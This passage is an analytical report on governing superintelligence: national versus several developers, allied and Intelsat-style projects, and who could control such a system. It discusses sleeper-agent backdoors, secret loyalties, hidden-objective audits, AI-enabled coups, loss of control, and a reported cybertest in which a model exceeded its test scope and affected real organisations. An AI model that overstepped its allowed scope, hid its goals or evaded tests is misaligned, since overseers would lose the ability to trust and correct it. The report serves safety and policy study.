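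So far, neither side seems close to acting on the worst interpretation. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr finds that most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

A state that gained a large lead could try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest discuss public promises, internal rules and instructions that would stop an AI from helping to destroy another country's sovereignty. But such promises would have to hold after the lead had removed most of the penalties for breaking them, and perhaps under a different president.

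Even partial reassurance could help. Suppose a Chinese planner sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that, if so, America will get it first, and a 50% chance that America would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 12.5%. Lowering only the last figure to 20% reduces the risk to 5%, which might be too small to justify a war between nuclear powers.

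### Whether fear of sabotage leads to restraint or secrecy

Fear of sabotage probably makes governments more likely to hide any attempt at a monopoly. A public programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would reveal the government's aim to rivals and put its best people and chips in a few places. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a monopoly project partly because it would invite attack.

A government that still wanted a monopoly would have good reasons to leave the companies in private hands for as long as possible. Officials could place staff inside a developer, classify part of its research and reserve some of its chips, while its public products carried on as before and satellite images of its data centre looked the same. Whether a state has formally nationalized its developers is therefore a poor guide to what it is doing, and rivals have a reason to suspect ordinary companies.

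Frontier training is hard to hide while it needs enormous sites. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws 130 to 180 megawatts, and a state trying to be first can't wait until a smaller cluster is enough. It could more easily hide the purpose of a known site than the site itself, but spies inside the company might still discover that purpose. The fear of sabotage should therefore deter some governments for now.

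That could change within a few years. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued for four years, work that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 1,600, drawing 2 to 3 megawatts. A government could hide that many chips in an ordinary office building with a good power supply.

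## Whether one state project would be safer than several developers

A forecast of what states will do doesn't settle what they should do, because they may well act unwisely. Suppose the US government could either merge its frontier developers into one centralised project or leave several in business under regulation. Hadshar and Davidson don't think centralisation is inevitable. Their rough research note for Forethought, updated in March 2025, compares these options on racing, security and the concentration of power.

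### Racing

Competing developers have a reason to move fast and may neglect safety to do so. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single American project would have no domestic competitor.

Hadshar and Davidson think this advantage may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. But customers often can't tell, since they may notice when a chatbot gives bad advice but not that it would deceive its developer.

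Merging the American companies into one project could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling their chips could put the United States further ahead and give it more time to slow down when the systems became dangerous, but China might centralise too. If the United States were 24 months from AGI and China were 30 months away, the United States would have six months to spare for testing. If pooling chips cut the American time to 18 months and China didn't react, that margin would double to 12 months. If China centralised as well and cut its own time to 22 months, the margin would shrink to four.

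The American project might not speed up, since it would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had set up a project to beat China would find it hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

### Security

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, and the government would probably give it the best protection available. If spies had an independent 30% chance of stealing the weights from each of three developers, they would have about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once.

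But a merged project would also be a more valuable target, so a foreign government might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. The project could also have more staff than the companies it replaced, which would give spies more people to bribe or blackmail. Hadshar gives the example of three laboratories with 100 staff each. If the government merged them and added a great deal of money to beat China, the project might have 1,000 staff, more than three times as many. A merger that added no staff would avoid this second risk.

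Hadshar and Davidson can't say whether a single project would make theft of model weights more or less likely overall. They expect it to be better at keeping weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which is unusually capable and would have a stronger reason to steal them. Since the government could also secure several companies, security alone is a fairly weak reason to merge them.

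### Concentration of power

When several companies build frontier models, each employs experts who could recognize misconduct at the others and would have a reason to expose it. If a state merged these companies into one project, most of those experts would have the same employer. Someone inside the project could then more easily make its models secretly loyal to a small group, because few outsiders would know enough to detect it.

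A single state project would probably give the public less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell good models at reasonable prices or lose customers, but a single project could withhold its best models. It would also have closer ties to the White House, because a president can follow one project much more closely than five companies. That would make it easier for whoever commanded the project to seize power.

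Officials could design the project to reduce these dangers. They could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, publish its risk assessments, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a later government could drop these rules. Hadshar and Davidson object that the rules would depend on policy, whereas competing companies must sell access to survive.

### A tentative verdict and what would reverse it

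Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is probably harmful, mainly because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain. They could be wrong if the government can't secure several developers, if regulation can't restrain competition between them, or if China would barely speed up in response to a merger. A convincing design for a single project that shared its models and resisted coups would also weaken their case.

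Their verdict depends heavily on how dangerous misaligned AI is, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. They put the risk of catastrophe from it below 10%, lower than many researchers' estimates. Suppose a merger would cut this risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger then breaks even if the risk from misaligned AI is 15%. At 10%, it removes two points of risk and adds three, so it does slightly more harm than good. At 50%, it removes ten points and is clearly worthwhile.

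A higher estimate of the risk supports a merger only if the merger would reduce that risk, and some of the most pessimistic researchers doubt it would. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI rate the risk of losing control as high under both a US national project and lightly regulated private development. They think the national project would reduce misuse but make war and lasting authoritarian rule more likely. They reject both options and want countries to work together to build the means to halt frontier development. However, the national project they rate races for global dominance, so a more cautious one might do better.

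### Fewer chances of a fatal error

Each additional developer adds another chance of a fatal mistake. If every developer had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance of at least one losing control would be 5% with one project, 14% with three and 23% with five. A careful developer might be unable to repair the damage. Spreading a pathogen, for example, is easier than protecting everyone from it.

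This calculation exaggerates the danger if developers use similar methods, because they would tend to fail or succeed together. More developers also means more attempts to find a safe method. If three developers each had an independent 40% chance of finding one, there would be a 78% chance that at least one succeeded. But the others would still have to adopt the method, and its inventor might want to keep it secret. Having several developers is therefore more attractive while people can still recover from mistakes than once a single mistake could be final.

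A single state project is easier to slow or stop. The government can order its own project to halt, but with five companies it has to find all their training runs and may have to defend its orders in court. Officials may not want to stop their own project, though, especially if they have staked their reputations on finishing first.

Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful developer would ignore it and get ahead. But a regulator could set the same threshold for several companies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. That would bring much of the benefit of a merger if officials could detect unapproved training runs.

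### What secrecy does to safety

A national project would probably be very secretive. Belfield recounts that the US government put much of the Manhattan Project's money into a trust account hidden from the vice president, the cabinet and Congress. The public had no chance to debate whether to race for the bomb, test it or use it.

Secrecy makes theft harder, but it also excludes people who might notice a mistake. Belfield argues that secrecy helped cause several Cold War panics, including American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which encouraged arms racing. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence to increase secrecy and so weaken public debate about the risks of superintelligence.

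Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy is particularly misleading about outside scrutiny. The break-ins of 2026 showed that a model can cause harm while its developers are still testing it, so AI developers need more independent checks than the Manhattan Project's physicists did.

Strict security would also change who would work on the project. Belfield describes government sites where staff work in windowless rooms, can't bring in personal devices, and need permission to attend conferences abroad. Investigators may ask about their finances, drug use and sex lives. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. Some people would welcome slower progress, but the project could also lose safety researchers, particularly foreign ones. The project could reduce the harm by publishing its safety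 methods and test results while keeping its model weights and training methods secret.

### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralised project would be wise, but proposes ways to make one safer. For example, a junior engineer who thought a half-trained model was trying to break out of its training environment could have the run halted immediately through a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so it couldn't manipulate them. The engineer might have to justify the halt to the project's auditors and risk team within an hour. If the auditors and risk team took the threat seriously, it would go to the project's board within several more hours. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production line pull a cord to stop the line.

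The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it legal power to block training and internal use. Staff would need its approval at several points:

- before training begins
- after the first stage of training
- before anyone uses the model internally
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

Each time, they would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The scientists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee in 1945 had much less power, because they weren't full members and the committee didn't have to follow their recommendations.

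Separate teams would audit the project's safety work and estimate its risks, so that the people managing a risk didn't also judge its size. Staff who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous while a representative argued their case before a panel.

These features would be better than trusting the project's leaders, but they have two serious weaknesses. First, Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may be able to produce a convincing safety case for very advanced models before it becomes possible to train them, so long pauses are likely, and a government afraid of China might not accept them. Second, the government might ignore the board. If its project had a superintelligence, there might be nobody powerful enough to make it obey, as a state can do with a private company that breaks the rules.

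### Sharing a project with allies

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. One model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get access in proportion to their contributions. Belfield ranks the partnership above both private and purely national projects on safety, legitimacy, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgements, though the one on peacefulness has a plausible basis. A president would struggle to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack in secret, so rivals would have less reason to fear one.

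The allies might still have little control. Belfield expects Washington to consult them but make the final decisions, though they could object or withdraw. Threatening to withdraw would give them a lot of leverage while the project needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips, but little once Washington has the finished system.

Intelsat, an international organisation that built a global satellite network, gave US allies formal votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States could have built the network alone but wanted a cooperative success to set against the Soviet Union. Under interim agreements signed in 1964, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed another 12.5% from other members, which required some European support. If members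 deadlocked for 60 days over matters such as budgets or launches, this extra requirement dropped to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding agreements, so it is a good precedent for setting up an international technology project quickly. It is a weaker precedent for controlling superintelligence because the US government already had a monopoly on launch rockets, whereas private companies own most AI chips. AI also matters much more to the military than communications satellites did, so governments have more reason to break an agreement.

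The philosopher William MacAskill adapts the model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, hire one or more companies to do the work, and invite other countries, including China, to join.

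The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters. Releasing weights, deploying a model or setting its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just over the two-thirds of votes required. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have a kill switch. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to decrypt them.

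These technical safeguards would make it harder for one government to take over, but running a model normally requires decrypting its weights. A government that seized a working data centre might therefore get the decrypted weights before the others could react. MacAskill also doubts that the US government would accept foreign kill switches, and suggests that each founding country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

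In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which presents another version of the proposal, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about such a project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that commercial incentives will lead companies to solve AI misalignment. If they do, governments would have less reason to accept the slow decisions and extra security risks of working together.

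### Choosing a design

| Design | What it needs in order to work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Secret national project | Excellent security, and leaders who listen to warnings and are willing to stop | Few people can spot mistakes, and rivals assume the worst |
| National project with outside checks | A board with legal power to halt work, expert auditors and protection for staff who object | The government overrides the board, or won't accept long pauses |
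| Several licensed developers | One pause threshold for all, strong security everywhere and inspectors who can find secret training runs | The weakest site leaks, or one careless developer makes a fatal mistake |
| Allied partnership | Allies' money, chips and trust, and an American government willing to share access | Costs and delays grow, as they did with the F-35, or Washington stops listening |
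| International project modelled on Intelsat | An enforceable treaty, a ban on outside frontier training and shared control of weights and chips | Decisions take too long, a host country seizes the system, or China stays out and races |

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They also suggest a compromise in which a central project would carry out only the first, most expensive stage of training and test the result for safety. It would then have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The central project would still hold the most capable model, so this arrangement would need outside checks too.

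Several licensed developers under one pause threshold seem the best starting point while the leading companies are close together. A government could still merge them later, but recreating independent competitors after a merger would be much harder. The case for waiting is weaker if an intelligence explosion could begin before officials could change course. MacAskill therefore recommends working out good designs for a project in advance, in case a sudden shock leads governments to set one up in a hurry.

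## Who would control a superintelligence once it exists

Every design for a superintelligence project puts somebody in charge, whether a company's directors, a president or a board of allied governments. The design determines who may lawfully give the system orders, but not whether the system will follow them.

A government that seized a superintelligence could have soldiers guarding the data centre but no reliable way to direct the system inside. Ukraine was in a similar position when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads but could not fire them, because Moscow kept the launch codes. The government could be even worse off than Ukraine, because an AI system, unlike a warhead without its codes, can keep pursuing whatever goals it already has.

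Control therefore depends on three things that ownership does not settle: whether the system obeys anyone, whom it obeys, and who can check that person.

### Whether the system obeys anyone

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers can't write those goals directly into a model, so they reward good behaviour during training and hope that the model learns the intended goals rather than similar ones, such as pleasing whoever scores its answers. If it learns the wrong goals, people can usually notice and retrain it. Loss of control means that the system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't correct it.

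Nobody knows how hard it will be to align a superintelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could range from "very easy to impossible". Engineers may not be able to learn from their failures as they normally do, because people could not undo a loss of control to a system more capable than themselves.

Some of the best evidence on current systems comes from Anthropic and from METR, which reviews Anthropic's claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment running through everything a model does is very unlikely. If a model did have it, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

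In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

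METR had given a similar reason a year earlier. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because those models could not do very much.

A model that can't carry out a long plan in secret is fairly safe whatever its goals are. But that inability is no evidence that its goals are good, and it becomes less reassuring as models improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The argument from limited ability fails by definition for a superintelligence, so its operators would have to rely on alignment training and safeguards, the parts of the case that METR found less convincing.

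METR's verdict was also somewhat out of date when it appeared, because it covered the models of July. METR had already recorded its observations on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 23 September. On tasks with checkable answers, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

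Models already exceed their instructions on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. A model may do this because it pursues its task too hard, without aiming to escape control, but nobody could claim full control of a system that exceeds its instructions in about a fifth of its runs.

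After disclosures of such incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates that risk as "low rather than very low" because the incidents had made the company less certain.

Developers also have a reason to interpret such incidents charitably. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed hacking incidents involving Claude on a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from that position, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Officials who ran their own superintelligence would have the same motive to play down its faults, and there might be no outside critic who knew enough to object.

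Two rival governments could each wrongly believe that they controlled their own AI systems. Cotra points out that developers would probably train the American and Chinese militaries' systems in broadly similar ways. If both were badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if the two systems had different goals. This is speculative, but state monopolies would not prevent it, since each government in this scenario already has exclusive possession of its own system.

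### Whose orders a trained system follows

If alignment works, the system will reliably behave as its developer intended. Whose wishes prevail will then depend on what those intentions were and how deeply the developer built them into the system.

Instructions are the quickest part to change. Whoever runs a model can start every conversation with a text stating which organisation the model works for and which requests it should refuse. A new owner could rewrite that text in a minute.

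Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec set out written principles for how the companies' models should treat conflicting instructions. The Model Spec establishes a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of a business that builds a product on the model, and the business's instructions outrank the user's. For a superintelligence, a ranking like this would come close to deciding who governs.

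The principles affect behaviour mainly through training. In one common method, the developer has the model answer many questions, scores the answers by how well they fit the principles, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The ranking then stays in the weights, whatever happens to the document. If a government edited only the constitution, the model might behave much as before.

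A change of owner would not by itself change the system's behaviour either. If Congress nationalized Halden, the invented developer from earlier examples, the model's weights would stay the same. A model that had learned to put Halden's policies above its customers' orders might treat the Secretary of Energy as another customer. Officials could tell it that the government now owned Halden, but its training would determine how it responded. A well-trained model should treat strangers' claims to be its new owners with caution, since thieves would make the same claim.

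Officials who hold the weights can retrain the model, and with today's models this often works. People have removed the refusals from open-weight models with fairly little extra training. Behaviour that nobody has noticed is harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the result isn't evidence that models develop such behaviour by themselves. But a government that had seized a model from a hostile company would have to worry that the company had done the same.

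### A board, a president or a legislature

Somebody has to come first in the ranking, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the most obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would have the final say whenever the constitution was unclear or needed changing.

A company's board may have less power in practice than it has by law. OpenAI's directors were within their rights when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which got Altman his job back within five days and led most of the directors to agree to go. If AI systems did most of the research, a chief executive would need few staff, and could defy the board as long as the systems took the chief executive's orders. Forethought also worries that a chief executive could outwit the directors or collude with them. Even if the board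 held firm, a company's largest shareholders would have political power that corporate rules were never meant to govern.

A president has an electoral mandate and can decide within minutes, which could matter in an attack. But presidents have always depended on other people to carry out their decisions. Officers can refuse an unlawful order, officials can delay one, and either can talk to a journalist. A system that puts the president's orders above everything else removes all those obstacles. Truman gave back the steel mills because he and his officials accepted the Supreme Court's ruling. If an AI system had been running the mills for a president who rejected the ruling, the owners would have got them back only if the system had been trained to obey the Court over the president.

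A legislature of several hundred people is harder for one person to capture, and writing general rules is its normal work. But it can't supervise a fast system from day to day, and it might take months to settle a question that needs an answer within hours.

Dividing control among the branches of government is probably best. Congress could decide what the system must never do, the president could give orders within those limits, and the courts could settle disputes. The United States already divides power over its army in roughly this way. But developers would have to train the system in advance for constitutional crises, such as a president declaring a court's ruling void. An army can get through such a crisis because thousands of officers each decide for themselves, whereas copies of a single model would probably all make the same decision.

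Cotra's proposal that developers train models to obey the law rather than the company has a similar purpose. It would work best for clear prohibitions, but much of the law is unclear, and a leader with a compliant legislature can change it. Somebody also has to tell the system what the current law is, which would give that person a good deal of power.

### Taking power without soldiers

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. He needed a lot of people to cooperate, and too few of them did. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or held back, and enough members got into the chamber to reject martial law within three hours, by 190 votes to none.

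Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, so that a very small group, or a single person, might be able to take power even in an established democracy.

A head of government or a general could take control most openly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Each replacement might have a respectable reason, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival's faster army. Once obedient systems did enough of the work, the leader would no longer need human supporters.

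Someone who controlled training could build a secret loyalty into an AI system. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test and then turn on the government after the army deployed them. AI systems that design other AI systems could pass the loyalty on to those systems, so an insider who acted early might control weapons that the army bought years later.

A few senior people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. They could use superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gather power until they were ready for a coup. They might stay within the law for most of that time.

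State ownership would stop a company's chief executive from having exclusive access to a superintelligence, but it would give a president lawful command of systems that might otherwise have taken a conspiracy to control. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to avoid a centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to design any such project so that its leaders can't use it for a coup.

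### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Davidson and colleagues' proposals start with the models' written principles. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup or to plant a hidden loyalty in another model. This would stop crude attempts. But a plotter could break a coup into tasks that look lawful one at a time, such as finding out which units guard the capital or drafting an emergency broadcast. A plotter with access to the weights could also train the refusals away. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security strong enough to stop even a developer's senior executives, although those executives normally set the security budget.

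Independent experts would also audit models for secret loyalties by studying the models, their training data and their training code. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This suggests that audits can work if auditors have that kind of access. A superintelligence would be much harder to audit, since it might understand the audit better than the auditors did.

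METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is for an auditor to get both evidence and independence. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR saw far more for its November study of research speed, but after Anthropic's cuts it could publish its overall conclusions about risk without most of its best evidence. A legislator would therefore have had to take METR's word for much of what supported those conclusions. A legislature would need to trust an auditor far more to accept the auditor's judgment on whether a president's AI system was secretly loyal to the president.

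The remaining safeguards would divide power. A government would buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, and nobody would command enough military AI to stage a coup alone. Developers would share their strongest models with several independent groups, which could include legislators and courts. Of all the proposals, these depend least on being able to read a model's goals. But they conflict with the secrecy that protects model weights from foreign spies, and a president might suspend them in a war. They would also fail if one system became too capable for the others to check.

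Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a state project have a special division to prepare for internal power grabs and foreign threats. This is sensible, but the division would need people or systems willing to act on its plans against the project's own leaders.

A coup could also put the AI system itself in power. Plotters can't ask many people to supervise a system whose purpose they are hiding, so they would have to trust it more than a lawful government would. If they misjudged its goals, they would already have removed the people best placed to stop it.

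### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, published in January 2026, extends the problem beyond one country. It argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a de facto world government, even if nobody set it up as one. The argument goes as follows:

1. Alignment works, so whoever governs the project decides what its systems obey.
2. An intelligence explosion quickly turns AGI into superintelligence.
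3. Nobody checks the project before it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The project can then decide what happens to the rest of the world, including whether to give any power back.

Forethought suggests that such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It calls this speculative and also describes other possible outcomes, including one in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

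The argument depends on a demanding standard of alignment. If alignment fails completely, the system governs instead of the project. If it fails partially, the system may follow the project's board on most matters but misunderstand it on a few. That might be good enough for running a company but very dangerous in a system strong enough to disarm every army.

The intelligence explosion would have to be fast, last a long time and depend little on outsiders. Evidence on speed is still thin, since estimates of Anthropic's acceleration range from almost nothing to nearly threefold. There is no direct evidence on how long an explosion would last. Dependence on outsiders is perhaps the biggest obstacle, because a project in California would need Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines until it had built replacements. Automating nearly the whole economy would also take an enormous number of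 robots.

Whether anyone could check the project in time depends on who runs it. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own state starts with far more force, can watch what the company does and can take it over. No one within the country has that power over a state project, but foreign governments could still threaten war or withhold parts for making chips, and demand a copy of the weights in return for restraint. A consortium of governments would be harder to check, since it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

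Forethought nevertheless prefers a consortium, because its members could oppose a member that became authoritarian. This trades some external checks for internal ones, which is worthwhile only if the members keep real power over the system after it surpasses them. A vote on a board isn't enough for that unless the system's training makes it comply with the vote.

The probabilities of the premises also multiply. Suppose alignment has a 60% chance of working, a sufficiently large explosion has a 30% chance, and, if both happen, there is a 50% chance that nobody restrains the project in time. The chance of a de facto world government would then be 9%. These figures are illustrative, and the 50% should rise if the explosion is faster. Still, even a reader who doubts every premise could think the outcome likely enough to plan for.

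Forethought proposes that a coalition of democracies govern the project for a limited period, then negotiate a permanent arrangement with AI's help. It justifies leaving out other countries partly by citing a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But opinion polls are weak evidence of how governments would behave with a superintelligence. Forethought also thinks a global democracy is unlikely to be feasible, because the United States would have to give up a lot of power.

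Each member's voting power would be fixed, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating many digital citizens. Countries outside the project would get major benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the model weights, neglect safety or attack because they feared a world government.

The time limit is the weakest part of the plan. Intelsat replaced its interim agreements with permanent ones, but no member could have used a communications satellite to stay in charge. The members of an AGI coalition might see no reason to renegotiate if nobody outside could make them. The limit would be more credible if the system were trained to stop taking the coalition's orders when the period ended, though a mistake in that training would be dangerous.

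### Slow arrival and several holders

If AI improved gradually and several organisations kept pace with one another, no single project could ever decide everyone's future. Courts could rule on the first disputes while the systems were still weak. Governments could use one developer's model to look for hidden loyalties in another's, and voters could remove leaders who misused AI before doing so became impossible.

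Cotra has considered trying to keep several companies at the same level for this reason, but sees a conflict with preventing an AI takeover. A tighter race leaves developers less time to work on alignment and control. The arrangement that best protects people from whoever controls a superintelligence may therefore also make people less likely to keep control of it. A government would also struggle to keep the companies level, since it would have to hold back the leader or help the others by just the right amount.

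Gradual progress can weaken human control too. Suppose a ministry lets AI draft its plans, then choose between them, then carry them out, because at each stage the system does better than the staff. After ten years the minister still signs every decision, but nobody at the ministry can tell a good plan from a bad one. The ministry's control then depends entirely on whether the system is aligned, even though no company has defied the government and nobody has staged a coup.

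### One seizure, before and after

Suppose Congress authorizes the president to take over Halden, an AI company, and officials arrive with troops. At this point Halden's best model is about as capable as a good engineer and runs in two data centres. The officials order a halt, and technicians cut the power to both data centres. The chief executive tells staff to resist, but they obey the officials to avoid prison.

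Government engineers and some of Halden's staff then spend two months testing the model and retraining it to follow a new chain of command. They understand most of what it does. They may miss a hidden loyalty, but the model can't yet do much to act on it. When a judge orders the administration to admit inspectors from Congress, the officials at the gate let them in.

Suppose Congress waits another eighteen months. At METR's current estimate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times in that period. Halden's system does almost all of the company's research, plans better than any general staff, and protects hospitals, banks and military networks from attacks by other AI. Copies of it run in forty data centres in nine countries. Congress then passes the same law, troops arrive at the same gate, and Halden's lawyers hand over the company by noon.

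The outcome of the takeover depends on how Halden trained the system. If Halden trained it to accept a lawful change of authority, the takeover may go more smoothly than the earlier one would have, because the system helps. If the system obeys the chief executive, officials own the buildings, but the chief executive still controls the system, which is better at strategy than anyone else in the world. If it obeys nobody, officials may not find out for some time, since the system writes many of the reports they rely on. If it obeys only the president, the takeover succeeds, but Congress and the courts may have lost their power over the president.

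The system's speed would make any resistance harder to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a state project copy CRITIC, an American alert system set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But if Halden's system thought a hundred times as fast as a person, it could do about four days of human thinking in an hour.

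| State power | Before the system exceeds its overseers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taking ownership | Officials get the weights, chips and buildings, and can use them | Officials get the same things, but the system may not follow their orders |
| Threatening staff with prison | Works well, because the staff run everything | Achieves little if the system can work without the staff |
| Cutting the power | Stops the model | Stops it only if officials can reach every copy, and disrupts hospitals, banks and defence |
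| Testing | Reveals most faults | Unreliable if the system can tell a test from real use |
| Retraining | Takes weeks, and people can check much of the result | May fail if the system hides what it has kept |
| Court orders | Bind the officials who carry out decisions | Bind the system only if its training put the courts above its commander |
| Armed force | Secures the sites | Secures the buildings, if the armed forces can operate without the system |

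The powers in the last column work reliably only if the system accepts them. A government therefore has to build in that acceptance while people can still test and correct the system, which means acting before anyone can prove it is superintelligent. Congress and the courts also have to protect their own authority by then, because a president who already commanded an obedient superintelligence would have little reason to share command of it with them.
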